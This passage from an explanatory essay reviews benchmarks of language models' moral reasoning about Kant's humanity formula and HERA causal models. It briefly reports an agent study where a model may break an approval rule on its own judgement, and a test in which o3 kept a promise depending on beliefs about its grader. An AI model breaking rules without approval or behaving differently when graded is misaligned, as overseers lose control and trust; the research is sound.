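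Fränken and colleagues gave the same 80 items to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, both now long out of date. Both models also gave lower permissibility ratings when the harm was a means or avoidable, and their ratings correlated with people's. Agreement was weaker for intention, partly because the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest rating.

### Naming the formula, applying it and acting on it

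A language model that can explain the humanity formula may still apply it inconsistently or fail to follow it when completing a task. Most benchmarks test something closer to explaining the formula than to applying or following it.

*MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. For these, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid. A separate set has 30 dilemmas for each of five moral theories, and a model has to reason only by the theory it is given. Another language model checks its reasoning against the criteria. The 14 models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, averaged 65.9 out of 100 for Kant's ethics and 64.8 for Bentham's utilitarianism. They did worse on Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0) and on David Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7), which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people.

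The Kantian score covers Kant's ethics as a whole, not just the humanity formula. A model could also earn points by mentioning dignity and autonomy without working out whether anyone in the case is being used. On the benchmark's main set, the models met fewer than half of the criteria for explaining how considerations bear on each other. However, two groups of experts who wrote high-quality answers to 30 of these dilemmas averaged 53 and 55, so a score in the sixties is not necessarily poor.

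Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench* underestimates the models because it checks their open-ended answers against an expert's list. They asked models to write their own lists for 100 of the dilemmas.

| Model | Share of the experts' points in the model's own list | Score of its open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
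| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |

This is good evidence that models have learned more of the relevant considerations than appear in their ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar also found that the models listed many relevant points that the experts had missed. But LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model, did better on the lists than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the lists may not separate strong moral reasoning from weak. Zhu and Lazar point out that a list shows what a model has learned, while an open-ended answer also requires organising that knowledge into an argument.

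There is less evidence about whether models apply a principle consistently. Zhu and Lazar cite research from 2026 in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Such details would not affect a model that used the causal test properly, because they change none of the equations, effects or goals.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave the trolley switch case to five frontier models. All five called pulling the lever permissible and described their reasoning as utilitarian. Reading 1 gives the same verdict for a different reason, so the case can't distinguish a utilitarian model from one that avoids using people. Loop and Man-in-Front would be better for telling them apart, because the number of lives is the same in both but Reading 1 treats them differently.

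*CORDA* (2026) tests whether models follow a ranked list of moral rules. In its version of the footbridge case, the highest rule prohibits direct physical harm to humans and a lower one requires minimising the number of people harmed, so a model that followed the list would not push the man. The benchmark counts a refusal to answer, or an answer in the wrong format, as choosing the default outcome, which here is not pushing. A model that refused every such question would therefore get the footbridge case right without applying the rules. Because the highest rule concerns harm, this case also can't show whether a model would recognise that a person is being used without being hurt, as Alice is when Bob gives her flowers to please Celia.

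A better test of consistency for the humanity formula would check that the verdict stays the same when a case is reworded without altering its causal model. It would also change a single causal fact, such as by adding the boulder, and check that the verdict changes if the principle requires it. Fränken and colleagues' method of generating dilemmas from causal graphs would be a natural starting point.

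Testing whether a model acts on a principle is harder, because the model must be doing something other than answering a question about ethics. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) concludes that post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, determines whether models act on their own moral judgement. One of its test sets contains 264 scenarios in which following a rule harms someone. A model working as an agent needs written approval for an action, but an absent third party will suffer a loss if the model waits. The model can wait, openly break the rule to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, who will respond too late.

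The study needed these scenarios because the option that follows the rule is usually also the less harmful one, which makes it hard to tell whether the rule or the harm is holding a model back. It found that when the two conflict, whatever keeps models from breaking rules pushes them towards following the rule rather than preventing the harm. This is relevant to giving a model a Kantian rule, but it doesn't test the humanity formula, because a model that waits for approval lets the third party suffer a loss without using them. The loss doesn't help the model achieve anything.

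The promise test on o3 is more relevant to Kant. It suggests that whether the late version kept its promise depended on its beliefs about its grader, not on its knowledge of the rule.

### Writing the causal model from a description

If language models are unreliable at applying the humanity formula, they could instead turn a description of a situation into the file that HERA needs, and HERA would apply the formula the same way every time. Wächter and Lindner, of the HERA group, had a similar idea before modern language models existed. They describe a planned component for the Immanuel robot that would translate moral situations into causal models, but they did not use it in their experiment.

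None of the studies described here measures whether a language model can write such a file. Fränken and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from graphs to stories, and found that GPT-4 could not reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote both versions of a scenario together. They had to generate the versions separately and supervise that stage. The same problem would affect work from stories to graphs. Current models may well do better, but this study can't show that.

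One of the published stories shows how hard the task can be even for a person. Noor, an architect, can renovate a park, which requires closing it to the public for a while. The story says that the closure is a means to better facilities, but one could write the equations in two ways:

```
closure as a means:        closed := renovate    betterPark := closed
closure as a side effect:  closed := renovate    betterPark := renovate
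```

If the builders could work while the park stayed open, the facilities would presumably still improve, so the second version seems more accurate, although the story supports the first. A language model that copied the story's wording would produce the first version, while one that reasoned about how renovations work might produce the second.

The choice doesn't affect the Kantian verdict here. Noor's goal is better facilities, which are good for the residents, so the residents are ends and both readings permit the renovation. The choice would matter if one group of residents lost the park and a different group enjoyed the new one. Reading 1 would then forbid the renovation under the first version and permit it under the second, assuming the closure is the only thing that affects the group that loses the park.

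The closest study to automatic translation is *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which used a language model called Gemma-4 31B to find dilemmas in four classic books. For each one, Gemma wrote a logical formula P for the situation and formulas D₁ and D₂ for two conflicting duties. A program called a solver then checked three conditions:

```
P ∧ D₁         can be true
P ∧ D₂         can be true
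P ∧ D₁ ∧ D₂    cannot be true
```

Of 185 candidates, 156 (84%) passed, which shows that a language model can often write logically coherent formulas for a moral conflict. The formulas may still misrepresent the book, because the solver never checks them against the text. For example, if Gemma wrote P as "nobody can do both", a dilemma could pass even if the character could easily have fulfilled both duties.

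The formulas also lack most of what HERA needs. They can require two things to be true together, but they don't specify which causes which, so a program can't use them to calculate what an intervention would change. They don't list who is affected or include a goal set.

A proper test could score each part of the file separately. To check the equations, researchers could ask people what would happen under various interventions and compare their answers with the model's. They could check the goals first on stories that state what the agent wants, then on stories like Hank's, where readers have to infer it. The affect relation would be the hardest part to score, because philosophers disagree about whether someone is affected by landing on a trolley track or only by being hit. A study could still measure how often a language model changes its list when the same story is reworded, and how often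 those changes reverse HERA's verdict.
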